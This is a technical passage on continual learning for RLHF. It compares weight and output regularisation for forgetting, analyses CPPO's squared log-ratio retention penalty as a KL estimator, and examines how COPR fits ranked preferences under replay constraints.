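CPPO's retention penalty, scaled by β(x), is a form of *function regularisation*, which penalises changes in a model's outputs. Many older methods against forgetting use *weight regularisation*, which penalises changes in the parameters instead. The same update can incur a large penalty under one approach and a small penalty under the other.

### Penalising changes in the parameters

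The simplest weight penalty, L2, is the squared distance between the new parameters and the old:

$$L_{\text{L2}}=\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

L2 treats all parameters alike, although some hardly affect the output. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, gives each parameter its own importance:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}=\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

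$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is large if a small change in $\theta_i$ strongly affects the log-probabilities of outputs on the old task. Memory aware synapses (MAS), from 2018, weights the squared changes by a different importance, the sensitivity of the squared length of the output vector $f_\theta$:

$$L_{\text{MAS}}=\sum_i\Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,\qquad \Omega_i=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f_\theta(s)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\Big|.$$

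MAS needs inputs but no labels. With either method, the developer measures importance at the end of a task and can then delete the data. The developer must still store each parameter's old value and importance, which takes 5.2 GB for a model with 1.3 billion parameters at two bytes per number. A developer who downloads a model without its training data can't measure importance on the original task.

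*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* derives a penalty of the EWC type from an output penalty. It starts from KL(old‖new), averaged over prompts from the old task, and expands it around the old parameters. The divergence and its first derivative are both zero there, so the leading term is

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^{\text{old}})^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{old}}).$$

Keeping only the diagonal of $F$ gives the EWC formula, except that the expectation runs over the old policy's own responses, whereas the original EWC used fixed pairs of inputs and labels. Such a weight penalty therefore approximates an output penalty on old prompts, but it ignores interactions between parameters and is reliable only for small changes.

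To illustrate the problem, suppose a policy with two parameters chooses between responses A and B to a single prompt, with $P(A)=\sigma(\theta_1\theta_2)$. The parameters start at $(\theta_1,\theta_2)=(0.2,\,5)$, so their product is 1 and $P(A)$ is 73%.

| New parameters | $P(A)$ | L2 | EWC | MAS | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.2) | 73% | 46.08 | 56.7 | 239.6 | 0 |
| (0.6, 5) | 95% | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.27 |

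Swapping the two values moves the parameters a long way and leaves the output exactly as it was. Raising $\theta_1$ by 0.4 cuts the probability of B from 27% to 5%. All three weight penalties charge over 100 times more for the harmless change. An optimiser would seldom make such a jump, but it does make small compensating changes, and the diagonal penalises those too. (The extreme reverse case, in which outputs change and no parameter moves, is impossible for a fixed input.)

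*RL Forgets!* also proposes continual policy optimisation (CPO), a weight penalty that takes less computation because it needs no Fisher estimate. CPO marks the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises the absolute size of any further change to them. The reasoning is that parameters with high Fisher values tend to receive larger updates, which holds only if other influences on the updates are fairly even.

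The paper tested CPO on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that learned five reasoning tasks in turn. Mean accuracy after the last task was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without this protection. Protecting randomly chosen parameters gave 56.2%, and using a squared penalty to protect the parameters CPO selects gave 57.4%. A squared penalty, which EWC and MAS also use, permits many small changes that can add up. The experiment did not include EWC or MAS, which weight each parameter by its importance and might have done better than a uniform squared penalty.

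### Penalising changes in the outputs

Function regularisation has the general form

$$L_{\text{func}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim M}\;D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

and its versions differ in the inputs $M$, the distance $D$ and the earlier policy that serves as the *anchor*.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no old data because it takes its inputs from the new task. Before training starts, it records the old model's output distribution for each new example, smoothed so that unlikely outputs still carry some weight. During training, it penalises the cross-entropy $-\sum_y q_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)\log q_\theta(y\mid s)$ between this distribution and the current model's, which is also smoothed. LwF works to the extent that the old model's outputs on new inputs reflect how it behaves on old ones.

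Policy consolidation, which Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath designed for reinforcement learning in 2019, uses several anchors. It links the active policy $\pi^{(1)}$ to a chain of hidden copies that change more and more slowly, and penalises the divergence between neighbours. In simplified form the penalty is

$$\sum_k w_k\,\text{KL}\big(\pi^{(k)}\,\|\,\pi^{(k+1)}\big).$$

The slow copies preserve older behaviour, so the method doesn't need to know when one task ends and another begins.

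Other methods store a small set of old inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with the old model's outputs, and penalise $\sum_j D(f_{\text{old}}(z_j),f_\theta(z_j))$. This measures drift on the old task directly, but the developer must keep some old data, and the penalty protects behaviour only on the stored inputs and others like them. COPR's constraints on stored samples are similar.

CPPO is closest to LwF, since both compare the old and new models on inputs from the new task. Unlike LwF, CPPO compares them only on the tokens that a policy generated, and it gives each response its own weight.

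### One probability per token

For token $y_i$ of a response, the retention penalty is

$$L^{\text{KR}}_i=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})-\log\pi_{t-1}(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})\big)^2.$$

The retention penalty needs one stored probability per position, whereas a full KL divergence sums over every token in the vocabulary and so needs the old policy's probability for each one at every position.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the saving in a footnote, for a batch of 512 summaries of up to 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and two bytes per number. They print 1.28 GB for the full distributions and $2.56\times10^{-5}$ GB for the generated tokens. Both figures are half of what the footnote's own factors give:

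$$512\times50\times50{,}000\times2=2.56\times10^9\text{ bytes}=2.56\text{ GB},$$

$$512\times50\times2=51{,}200\text{ bytes}=5.12\times10^{-5}\text{ GB}.$$

The calculation seems to omit the final factor of 2, which the footnote labels "Bit" instead of bytes. The error affects both figures equally, so the saving is still a factor of 50,000.

Storing 2.56 GB would have been inconvenient but manageable on the 32 GB graphics cards used for these runs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and responses of 1,000 tokens, however, the full distributions for 512 responses would take 131 GB. A developer could avoid storing them all by running the old policy again on each small group of responses during training. For CPPO's groups of eight summaries, this means holding only 40 MB at a time, but rerunning the policy adds computation to every pass over the batch.

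*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that earlier RLHF work already estimated the KL penalty from sampled tokens, because computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory. CPPO also uses sampled tokens, but it squares the difference and weights it by response.

### Why the squared difference acts like a KL penalty

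Zhang and colleagues justify the squared difference by reporting that it worked. Later papers on KL estimators supply a better reason. Write $\ell=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)-\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid s)$ for the log-ratio of a whole response. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\ell=\sum_y\ell\,\nabla\pi_\theta+\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

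The last sum equals $\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, what remains is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

Half the squared log-ratio has the gradient $\nabla\tfrac12\ell^2=\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The two gradients are identical when averaged over responses from the current policy. CPPO omits the factor of one half, so its penalty's gradient is twice as large for the same coefficient.

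Tang and Munos published this result in June 2025 in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Liu, Liu and colleagues proved it again that October in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, and showed that PPO's usual KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, has the same gradient.

On average, half the squared log-ratio between the new and old policies has the same gradient as the KL divergence, but not the same value. If the old policy chose A and B equally often and the new one chooses A 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.193, while half the squared log-ratio averages 0.172. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.222 for both. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the general value of the squared estimate as $\tfrac12\text{Var}(\ell)+\tfrac12\text{KL}^2$, where $\ell$ is the log-ratio. The squared estimate is therefore sound as a training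 penalty but unsuitable for reporting how far a policy has moved.

Other estimators have the right average but the wrong gradient. The plain log-ratio $\ell$ averages exactly to the divergence, but its gradient averages to zero when it is used as a loss, so it does not restrain the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO without a critic, uses $\ell+e^{-\ell}-1$, which also has the right average. Both *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Tang and Munos show that its average gradient is that of KL(old‖new) instead.

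The two penalties also pull on a single response with different strengths. If the new policy has made a response ten times as probable, the squared penalty multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by 2.30 and GRPO's penalty multiplies it by 0.9. If the new policy has made the response a tenth as probable, the factors are −2.30 and −9. Liu and colleagues therefore expect GRPO's penalty to be too weak when a response has become more probable and unstable when it has become less probable.

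The squared penalty has less experimental than theoretical support. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and found that subtracting $\ell$ from the reward was stable, while using $\ell$ as a loss was often unstable. They didn't test the squared version. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the squared penalty and found that it gave steadier gradients than either alternative. Diffusion models don't generate text one token after another, so that result may not apply to CPPO.

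CPPO's version also departs from the theory in two ways. First, it squares the difference for each token instead of for the whole response. If one token's log-ratio is +0.5 and the next token's is −0.5, the response is exactly as probable as before, yet the token penalties add up to 0.5. Second, as Tang and Munos point out, penalties on separate tokens produce only part of the full gradient because they leave out each token's effect on later tokens.

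The other departure is the weight β(x), because a weighted average of these gradients is no longer the gradient of a KL divergence. This does limited harm, since the gradient for each response is zero when its probability matches the old one, so the old policy remains a minimum of the penalty whatever the weights.

### Samples from an older policy

The equality also requires responses from the current policy, which PPO has only for the first update on each batch. CPPO's summarisation runs update the policy after every eight responses, so the other 255 updates on each batch use responses from an earlier version of the policy.

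In the example with A and B, responses drawn from the old policy give a gradient of 0.413 instead of 0.222. The old policy writes B half the time and the new one only a fifth of the time, so old samples give more weight to B, whose probability has changed by the larger factor. A developer can correct this by multiplying each response's penalty by $\pi_\theta(y\mid s)/\pi_{\text{sample}}(y\mid s)$ and holding that ratio constant while computing the gradient. Liu and colleagues say that off-policy training needs both this correction and PPO's clipping, and that implementations of KL losses commonly omit both. CPPO's retention term has no such ratio.

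The omission hardly matters when the policy stays near the old one, because half the squared log-ratio and both directions of KL then reduce to the same quadratic form in the Fisher matrix. PPO's clipping helps keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch.

Old samples may even be better for retention. Suppose that the old policy wrote A and B equally often and the new one writes B once in 1,000 responses. A batch of 512 responses from the new policy would contain no B about 60% of the time, and the penalty would then have no sample of B with which to raise B's probability. Half the responses from the old policy would be B, each with a squared log-ratio of 38.6. If CPPO's pseudocode is right and $\pi_{t-1}$ writes every response, the penalty preserves old responses better than an ordinary KL penalty does, but with a larger bias relative to the KL gradient.

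### Old behaviour measured on new prompts

CPPO's theoretical objective applies the penalty to prompts from old tasks, but in practice CPPO computes it on the new task's prompts. The penalty therefore preserves old behaviour only to the extent that the policy's outputs on both sets of prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way.

A second model, with two parameters, shows that a penalty on new prompts doesn't measure how much the policy changes on old ones. Let $P(A)=\sigma(\theta_1u+\theta_2v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are features of the prompt, and start both parameters at 0. New prompts have $(u,v)=(1,1)$, and training on them adds 0.2 to each parameter, so $P(A)$ rises from 50% to 60%. If old prompts have features $(1,5)$, $P(A)$ on them rises to 77%. If they have features $(1,-1)$, it stays at 50%. The penalty has the same value in both cases, so it is too weak in the first and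 restricts learning unnecessarily in the second.

EWC with importances from the old prompts distinguishes the cases. Its penalty for the update is 0.13 if the old prompts are $(1,5)$ and 0.01 if they are $(1,-1)$. The best argument for weight regularisation is that its importances retain some information about the old task after the data are gone.

*RL Forgets!* proves a guarantee for divergence on the old prompts. If rewards on the old task span a range $B$ and responses have at most $H$ tokens, the change in expected reward is at most

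$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token along the old policy's own responses. For $B=1$ and $H=50$, a divergence of 0.0004 limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.04 the limit reaches 1, the whole range, and guarantees nothing. Useful protection from this bound therefore takes a very small divergence.

The paper also compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty on current prompts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% but lowered accuracy immediately after each task from 59.3% to 58.7%. Across three model sizes, the penalty consistently lowered accuracy immediately after each task but did not consistently raise final accuracy.

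### Which policy is the anchor?

According to its appendix, CPPO uses $\pi_{t-1}$, the finished policy from the previous task, as the reference model. In its single-task experiments, it uses the pretrained model instead. Because the reference model changes after every task, small losses can accumulate. A response that loses 20% of its probability in each of ten tasks ends with 11% of its original probability.

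PPO's ordinary KL penalty seems to stay on as well. Besides the starting coefficient of 0.1, CPPO's settings list a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000, which belong to an adaptive controller. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives its rule:

$$\kappa_{\text{new}}=\kappa\,(1+K e),\qquad e=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big).$$

The controller raises $\kappa$ when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below it, and $K$ sets how fast $\kappa$ changes. For a 50-token summary, a target of 6 allows an average divergence of 0.12 per token, which is a fair amount of drift.

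The CPPO paper doesn't specify the reference policy for the ordinary KL penalty during task 2. If it is also $\pi_{t-1}$, the two penalties largely duplicate each other. On fresh samples, before any normalisation of the advantages, the KL penalty contributes $0.1\,\ell$ to a token's own pull and the retention penalty contributes $2\ell$ at β = 1. If the unexplained "reg-coef" of 0.1 scales the retention penalty, that penalty contributes $0.2\,\ell$ instead. In either case, CPPO behaves much like PPO with a stronger KL penalty that varies from response to response.

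If the ordinary penalty instead uses the original supervised model $\pi_0$ as its reference, the two anchors can conflict. Suppose that task 1 raised the probability of a good response from 10% to 80%. With equal weights and no new reward, the policy that minimises the sum of the two KL penalties is the normalised geometric mean of the anchors. This policy gives the good response 40% of the time, so the penalty towards $\pi_0$ undoes much of the gain from task 1. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* studies a related conflict between staying near the initial policy and staying near the current one, and replaces the two penalties with a single weighted objective.

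### The reward model can forget too

The reward model, like the policy, learns from one task after another. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons for CPPO's two summarisation tasks in turn, running the second step with and without MAS. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each model ranked as the labellers did.

| Reward model | Task 1 pairs | Task 2 pairs |
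|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.744 | – |
| After task 2, with MAS | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| After task 2, without MAS | 0.697 | 0.750 |
| Reference reward model, trained on all the data | 0.762 | 0.759 |

MAS reduced the drop in accuracy on task 1 from 4.7 percentage points to 2.4. With MAS, the model ordered about 1,050 more of the 45,148 test pairs correctly, far more than chance variation in the test set would explain. Its accuracy on task 2 was 0.14 points lower, a difference of 54 pairs out of 38,481. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary across repeated training runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

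A reward model outputs a single score $r$, so when MAS is applied to it, the standard importance of parameter $\theta_i$ is the average of $|2r\,\partial r/\partial\theta_i|$, which depends on the raw score. Adding a constant to every score changes no preference, but it would change which samples count most towards importance. A sensitivity measure based on the difference between two scores would avoid this.

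The accuracy figures only weakly support CPPO's assumption that the new reward model scores responses to old prompts much as the previous one did. Models with error rates of 25.6% and 28.0% could disagree on anywhere from 2.4% to 53.6% of the pairs, depending on how far their errors overlap. Accuracy also depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while CPPO's threshold for a high reward depends on the size of the scores. The paper does not report the correlation between the two models' scores on the same old responses, which would test the assumption directly. If preferences about old prompts have changed, MAS would help preserve outdated judgements.

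The results suggest that the reward model's forgetting harms the policy, even though CPPO never scores an old prompt after task 1. After task 2, plain PPO's score on task 1 fell by 0.080 with the MAS-trained reward model and by 0.144 with the other. Perhaps a reward model that retains the first labellers' preferences also rewards the qualities they liked in responses to new prompts, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

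Orthogonal gradient descent is another way to update a reward model. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses it to extend a model of people's preferences among generated images to the output of newer image generators. The method removes from each new gradient the part that lies along stored gradient directions from the old task. If the new gradient is $(3,4)$ and the stored direction is $(1,0)$, the update uses $(0,4)$. To first order, such a step leaves the old outputs unchanged, but each stored direction takes up memory and leaves fewer directions for learning.

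Other methods avoid a separate reward model. *φ-DPO* (2026), on models that process images and text, describes relearning a reward model at every step as infeasible and adapts DPO instead. That claim is too strong in general, since Zhang and colleagues relearned their reward model for each task, but every such update does require new comparisons. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, still lists reward models that adapt continually as an open problem.

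DPO does not remove the forgetting, however. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, one set after the other, in both orders. After the second stage, accuracy on the earlier objective had fallen to 61.4% in one order and 55.4% in the other, where 50% would mean no preference relative to the base model.

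## COPR: fitting new preferences under constraints from old ones

A policy trained with DPO on one objective after another forgets the earlier ones, and the DPO loss has no natural stopping point. COPR is meant to fix both weaknesses. For each prompt, it calculates how probable the human-ranked responses should be relative to one another, and trains the policy to match those proportions. It also stores some prompts with their target proportions, so that training on later tasks can also check the policy against earlier ones.

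Zhang and colleagues first described the method in October 2023 as continual optimal policy fitting (COPF). That version mixed 1% of the old data into each new task and penalised departures from the old targets with a fixed weight. In a February 2024 preprint, they renamed it COPR, stored 5% of the old data, and gave each old task a penalty weight that changes during training. For the version published at ACL 2025, they replaced the KL divergence in the loss with a squared difference of log-probabilities and added a random factor to the reward formula.

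### A loss with no stopping point

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B and the dataset contains many judgements of this pair, the policy that minimises DPO's loss with a KL coefficient of κ = 0.5 multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 16. But preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, and a single judgement is 100% in favour of the winner. The Bradley–Terry model can match that figure only if the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by an infinite amount. Dividing an infinite gap by κ leaves it infinite, so the KL coefficient no longer limits how far the policy moves.

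Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that they also regarded the separate reward model as an important source of regularisation. In practice a reward model doesn't fit its comparisons perfectly, so A's lead stays finite and κ keeps its effect. DPO loses this protection because it drops the reward model.

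Their remedy starts from a general objective, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid s)\big)\big]-\kappa\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the competing responses. If $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. With this $\Psi$, raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, so the rise from 99% to 99.9% counts for only 0.009. For a single judged pair, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-odds of the preferred response have risen by $1/(2\kappa)$. In a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO overfitted but IPO did not.

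Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to grow in continual learning, because each replay of a stored pair widens its gap. They later linked it to *preference collapse*, in which a policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so their claim that the preferred response's probability goes to 1 and the other's to 0 is slightly too strong. If both start at 10%, the loss also falls when the preferred response drops to 1% and the other to 0.01%.

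Preference collapse is not specific to DPO either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), which introduced the term, treats it as an extreme case of a bias that KL regularisation causes in RLHF. At κ = 0.1, for example, RLHF turns a 73% majority into odds of about 22,000 to 1, even with an accurate reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that PPO and DPO both over-optimise despite the KL penalty, and proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

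DPO's defenders can point to models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO, but that these models then set off a wave of research. How much DPO's lack of a reward model matters may depend on the data. In *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), policies trained to reproduce a reward model's scores performed similarly to direct methods on unbiased preference data, but significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

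Short training also limits the damage, because a pair's effect on the policy weakens as its gap grows. At κ = 0.5, the effect falls to about 1/75 of its initial strength once the odds have risen by a factor of 22,000. With a single pass over the data, training may end well before the odds rise that far. COPR's experiments also used little replay. The policy makes one pass over the new and stored data for each task, so in a sequence of three tasks it trains on a stored pair from the first task only three times.

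COPR needs its stored examples as well as its bounded targets, because a finite target for each pair does not prevent forgetting by itself. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on commonsense and mathematics data and then on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With both DPO and IPO, the models then scored significantly lower on the commonsense and mathematics tests, which have little to do with those comparisons.

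### From a ranking to target proportions

COPR starts from the optimal policy for task $t$, $\pi_t^*\propto\pi_{t-1}\exp(r_t/\kappa)$. To avoid computing the constant $Z_t(s)$, it considers only the $J$ responses that people ranked, $Y_s=\{y_1\prec\dots\prec y_J\}$, with $y_J$ the best. Their relative probabilities form what Zhang and colleagues call the *sampling distribution*:

$$P_t^*(y\mid Y_s)=\frac{\pi_t^*(y\mid s)}{\sum_{y'\in Y_s}\pi_t^*(y'\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid s)\,e^{A(y)/\kappa}}{\sum_{y'\in Y_s}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid s)\,e^{A(y')/\kappa}}.$$

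$Z_t(s)$ cancels because it divides every term. Any constant added to all rewards for the prompt also cancels, leaving only the advantage $A(y)$, which here is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the expected reward for its prompt. COPR therefore avoids CPPO's problem of comparing rewards across prompts.

The advantage comes from the response's place in the ranking:

$$A(y_j)=b\cdot\frac{2j-J-1}{J-1},\qquad b\sim\text{Beta}(J-1,\,2).$$

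The factor $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean $(J-1)/(J+1)$. Four responses have advantages of $-b$, $-b/3$, $b/3$ and $b$, and a pair has $-b$ and $b$. The two earlier versions used $(2j-J-1)/J$ without a random factor, which gives a pair −1/2 and +1/2. COPF could also draw the advantages from a normal distribution and sort them.

Since no advantage exceeds 1 in magnitude, the target odds of the best response over the worst are at most $e^{2/\kappa}$ times the old odds. At κ = 0.5, the preprint's setting, this limit is about 55 times the old odds. The preprint recommends κ from 0.1 to 1, but at 0.1 the limit is about 485 million times, which hardly protects minority preferences.

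Consider a pair for which the old policy's relative probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.6 for the rejected one. With $b$ at its mean of 1/3 and κ = 0.5, the target for the preferred response is

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{2/3}}{0.4\,e^{2/3}+0.6\,e^{-2/3}}=\frac{0.779}{0.779+0.308}\approx0.717.$$

The table shows how three losses change as the policy's relative probability for the preferred response rises, with κ = 0.5 throughout.

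| Preferred response | DPO | COPR, KL divergence (2023–24) | COPR, squared log difference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.693 | 0.217 | 0.451 |
| 50% | 0.597 | 0.104 | 0.226 |
| 71.7% | 0.414 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.241 | 0.101 | 0.568 |
| 99% | 0.079 | 0.286 | 5.64 |

Both COPR columns use the same target to isolate the effect of the loss. DPO's loss is still falling at 99%, while both of COPR's losses reach zero at 71.7% and then rise. IPO also has a finite stopping point, which would be 64% here. COPR's own contribution is a target for a whole ranking that it can store as a few numbers and check during later tasks.

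The target does not reflect what share of people agree with a judgement. A judgement that 55% of people share and one that 99% share produce the same target, apart from the random factor. COPR gives the rejected response some probability, but that probability doesn't estimate how many people would have preferred it.

The random factor $b$ can reverse the preference that the policy learns. In the example, the target for the preferred response falls below 50% when $b$ is below 0.101, which happens in 19% of draws. If COPR draws $b$ once for each prompt, the policy keeps learning to favour the rejected response for those prompts. Drawing $b$ again at every use would average the effect out.

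Differences in length are a harder problem, because $\pi_{t-1}(y\mid s)$ is the probability of a whole response, and ten extra tokens can make it nearly 10,000 times smaller. The largest correction at κ = 0.5 is a factor of 55, so if the preferred response is ten tokens longer, the target would still make it about 170 times less probable than the other response. This follows from the KL-regularised objective, under which a small difference in reward produces only a small change in the policy. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would help, but the targets would no longer match the optimal policy in the formula.

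### Why the fitting loss changed

The two earlier versions minimise $\text{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_t^*)$, where $P_\theta$ is the sampling distribution of the policy under training. The 2025 version gives every ranked response the same weight:

$$J_t^{\text{fit}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\frac1J\sum_{y\in Y_s}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y_s)-\log P_t^*(y\mid Y_s)\big]^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a squared loss because the KL divergence weights each response by $P_\theta$, so a good response that the policy rarely writes contributes almost nothing to the loss. If the preferred response in the example has a relative probability of only 0.001, the gradient that raises its log-odds is 0.008 under the KL divergence and 6.57 under the squared loss.

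However, the code printed with both earlier versions doesn't match their formulas. It calls PyTorch's `kl_div` with the target as the second argument, which computes $\text{KL}(P_t^*\,\|\,P_\theta)$ and weights each response by its target. For the same pair, this gives a gradient of 0.72. If the experiments used this code, the stated reason for the change applies to the earlier formulas but much less to the earlier results.

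The squared loss also penalises overshooting heavily. At 99%, it is about 20 times the KL divergence because the rejected response's log-probability is far below its target. This suits a method meant to stop gaps from widening, but it gives a few responses with extreme log-ratios a lot of influence.

### Ratios leave the total free

Matching relative probabilities is not always enough to match the policy itself. Proposition 1 in the COPR paper states that $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$ on all the responses that $\pi^*$ can produce to a prompt if and only if the two policies have the same sampling distribution on every proper subset of at least two of those responses.

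The proof uses the fact that if the proportions within a subset match, then $\pi_\theta(y\mid s)=\gamma\,\pi^*(y\mid s)$ for every response in it, where $\gamma$ is a constant scaling factor. Subsets that share a response must have the same $\gamma$, so one constant applies to all responses. Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, $\gamma=1$.

The last step sums over all possible responses, so it needs the condition that Zhang and colleagues call sufficient sampling. People rank only a handful of responses, which leaves $\gamma$ undetermined. Suppose the two responses in the example have actual probabilities of 4% and 6%. The policy can match the target proportions by assigning them 7.17% and 2.83%, or 0.0717% and 0.0283%. The fitting loss is zero in both cases, but in the second, 99.9% of the policy's probability goes to responses that nobody ranked.

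Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error. With $p$ for the total probability of the ranked responses under $\pi^*$,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)\ \ge\ \gamma p\log\gamma+(1-\gamma p)\log\frac{1-\gamma p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is 2.40, which is a large error. But a 50-token response may have a probability of about $10^{-20}$, so $p$ is usually tiny and the bound is practically zero for any such $\gamma$. This small bound is not reassuring, because the policy could be almost anything outside the ranked responses without affecting the fitting loss or the bound. The paper gives more direct evidence from a training run in which the policy failed to learn preferences effectively when the ranked responses lost probability together.

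To counter this, the preprint added a supervised loss on the best response, $J_t^{\text{sft}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_J\mid s)$, and the 2025 version kept it. The full objective for the new task is $J_t=J_t^{\text{fit}}+J_t^{\text{sft}}$. In the example, the supervised loss is 2.64 for the first solution and 7.24 for the second, so training favours the first.

This addition brings back a loss without a finite stopping point, because $-\log\pi_\theta$ reaches zero only at a probability of 1. The fitting loss limits how far it pushes the policy. If the two responses in the example were the only possible ones, the sum of the two losses would be lowest when the preferred response had a probability of 78% instead of 72%. When other responses are possible, the policy can raise the probabilities of both ranked responses while keeping their ratio fixed, which lowers the total probability of the unranked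 responses.

### Does the reward formula imitate a reward model?

Zhang and colleagues designed the formula to imitate a reward model that has not fully fitted its data, because Azar and colleagues had attributed RLHF's robustness to such underfitting. They derive the even spacing of the advantages by assuming one pass over the comparisons and initial scores close to zero. Each comparison then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by $\tfrac{\eta}{2}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The response in position $j$ wins $j-1$ comparisons and loses $J-j$, so its score becomes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(2j-J-1)$. With four responses, the scores are $-1.5\eta$, $-0.5\eta$, $0.5\eta$ and $1.5\eta$.

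The initial scores need to be equal but not close to zero, because the loss depends on their differences. The spacing also stays fairly even with further training. With $\eta=1$, a second update puts the top two scores at 1.94 and 0.62, a ratio of 3.1 instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the COPF version that the relation stops being linear once scores grow large.

The assumption that each response has its own independent score is much less realistic. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Halfway through its single epoch, it has already learned from thousands of other comparisons and no longer scores new responses equally. The gap between two scores can therefore reflect how much better one response is than the other. COPR's formula reproduces the modest scale of an underfitted model's scores, but its gaps don't carry this information.

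The random factor comes from a second assumption, that the rewards of the $J$ responses are independent draws from a uniform distribution. Under this assumption, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards does follow a Beta$(J-1,2)$ distribution, which is a convenient closed form. However, the COPF version had cited evidence that the scores of well-trained reward models follow a normal distribution.

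The formula also doubles the derived range, since advantages that run from $-b$ to $b$ differ by $2b$. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that κ can compensate for any change of scale, but the doubling means that κ = 0.5 has the same effect as κ = 0.25 would with the derived range. Without the doubling, the target in the example would be 56% instead of 72%.

How much COPR shifts the odds between two responses also depends on how many responses people ranked together. In a ranking of nine, neighbouring responses differ in advantage by 0.2 on average, which multiplies the odds of the higher-ranked response over the lower by 1.5 at κ = 0.5. If people had compared the same two responses as a pair, the factor would be 3.8 at the mean value of $b$.

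### One constraint for each old task

After each task $i$, COPR saves a random part of its data in a replay buffer $R_i$, with the target probability of each stored response. During later tasks, it requires that

$$C_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim R_i}\,\frac1J\sum_{y\in Y_s}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y_s)-\log P_i^*(y\mid Y_s)\big]^2-d_i\ \le\ 0.$$

The threshold $d_i$ is the squared error on the buffer when the new task begins. Every constraint therefore starts at zero, and any increase in the average error violates it.

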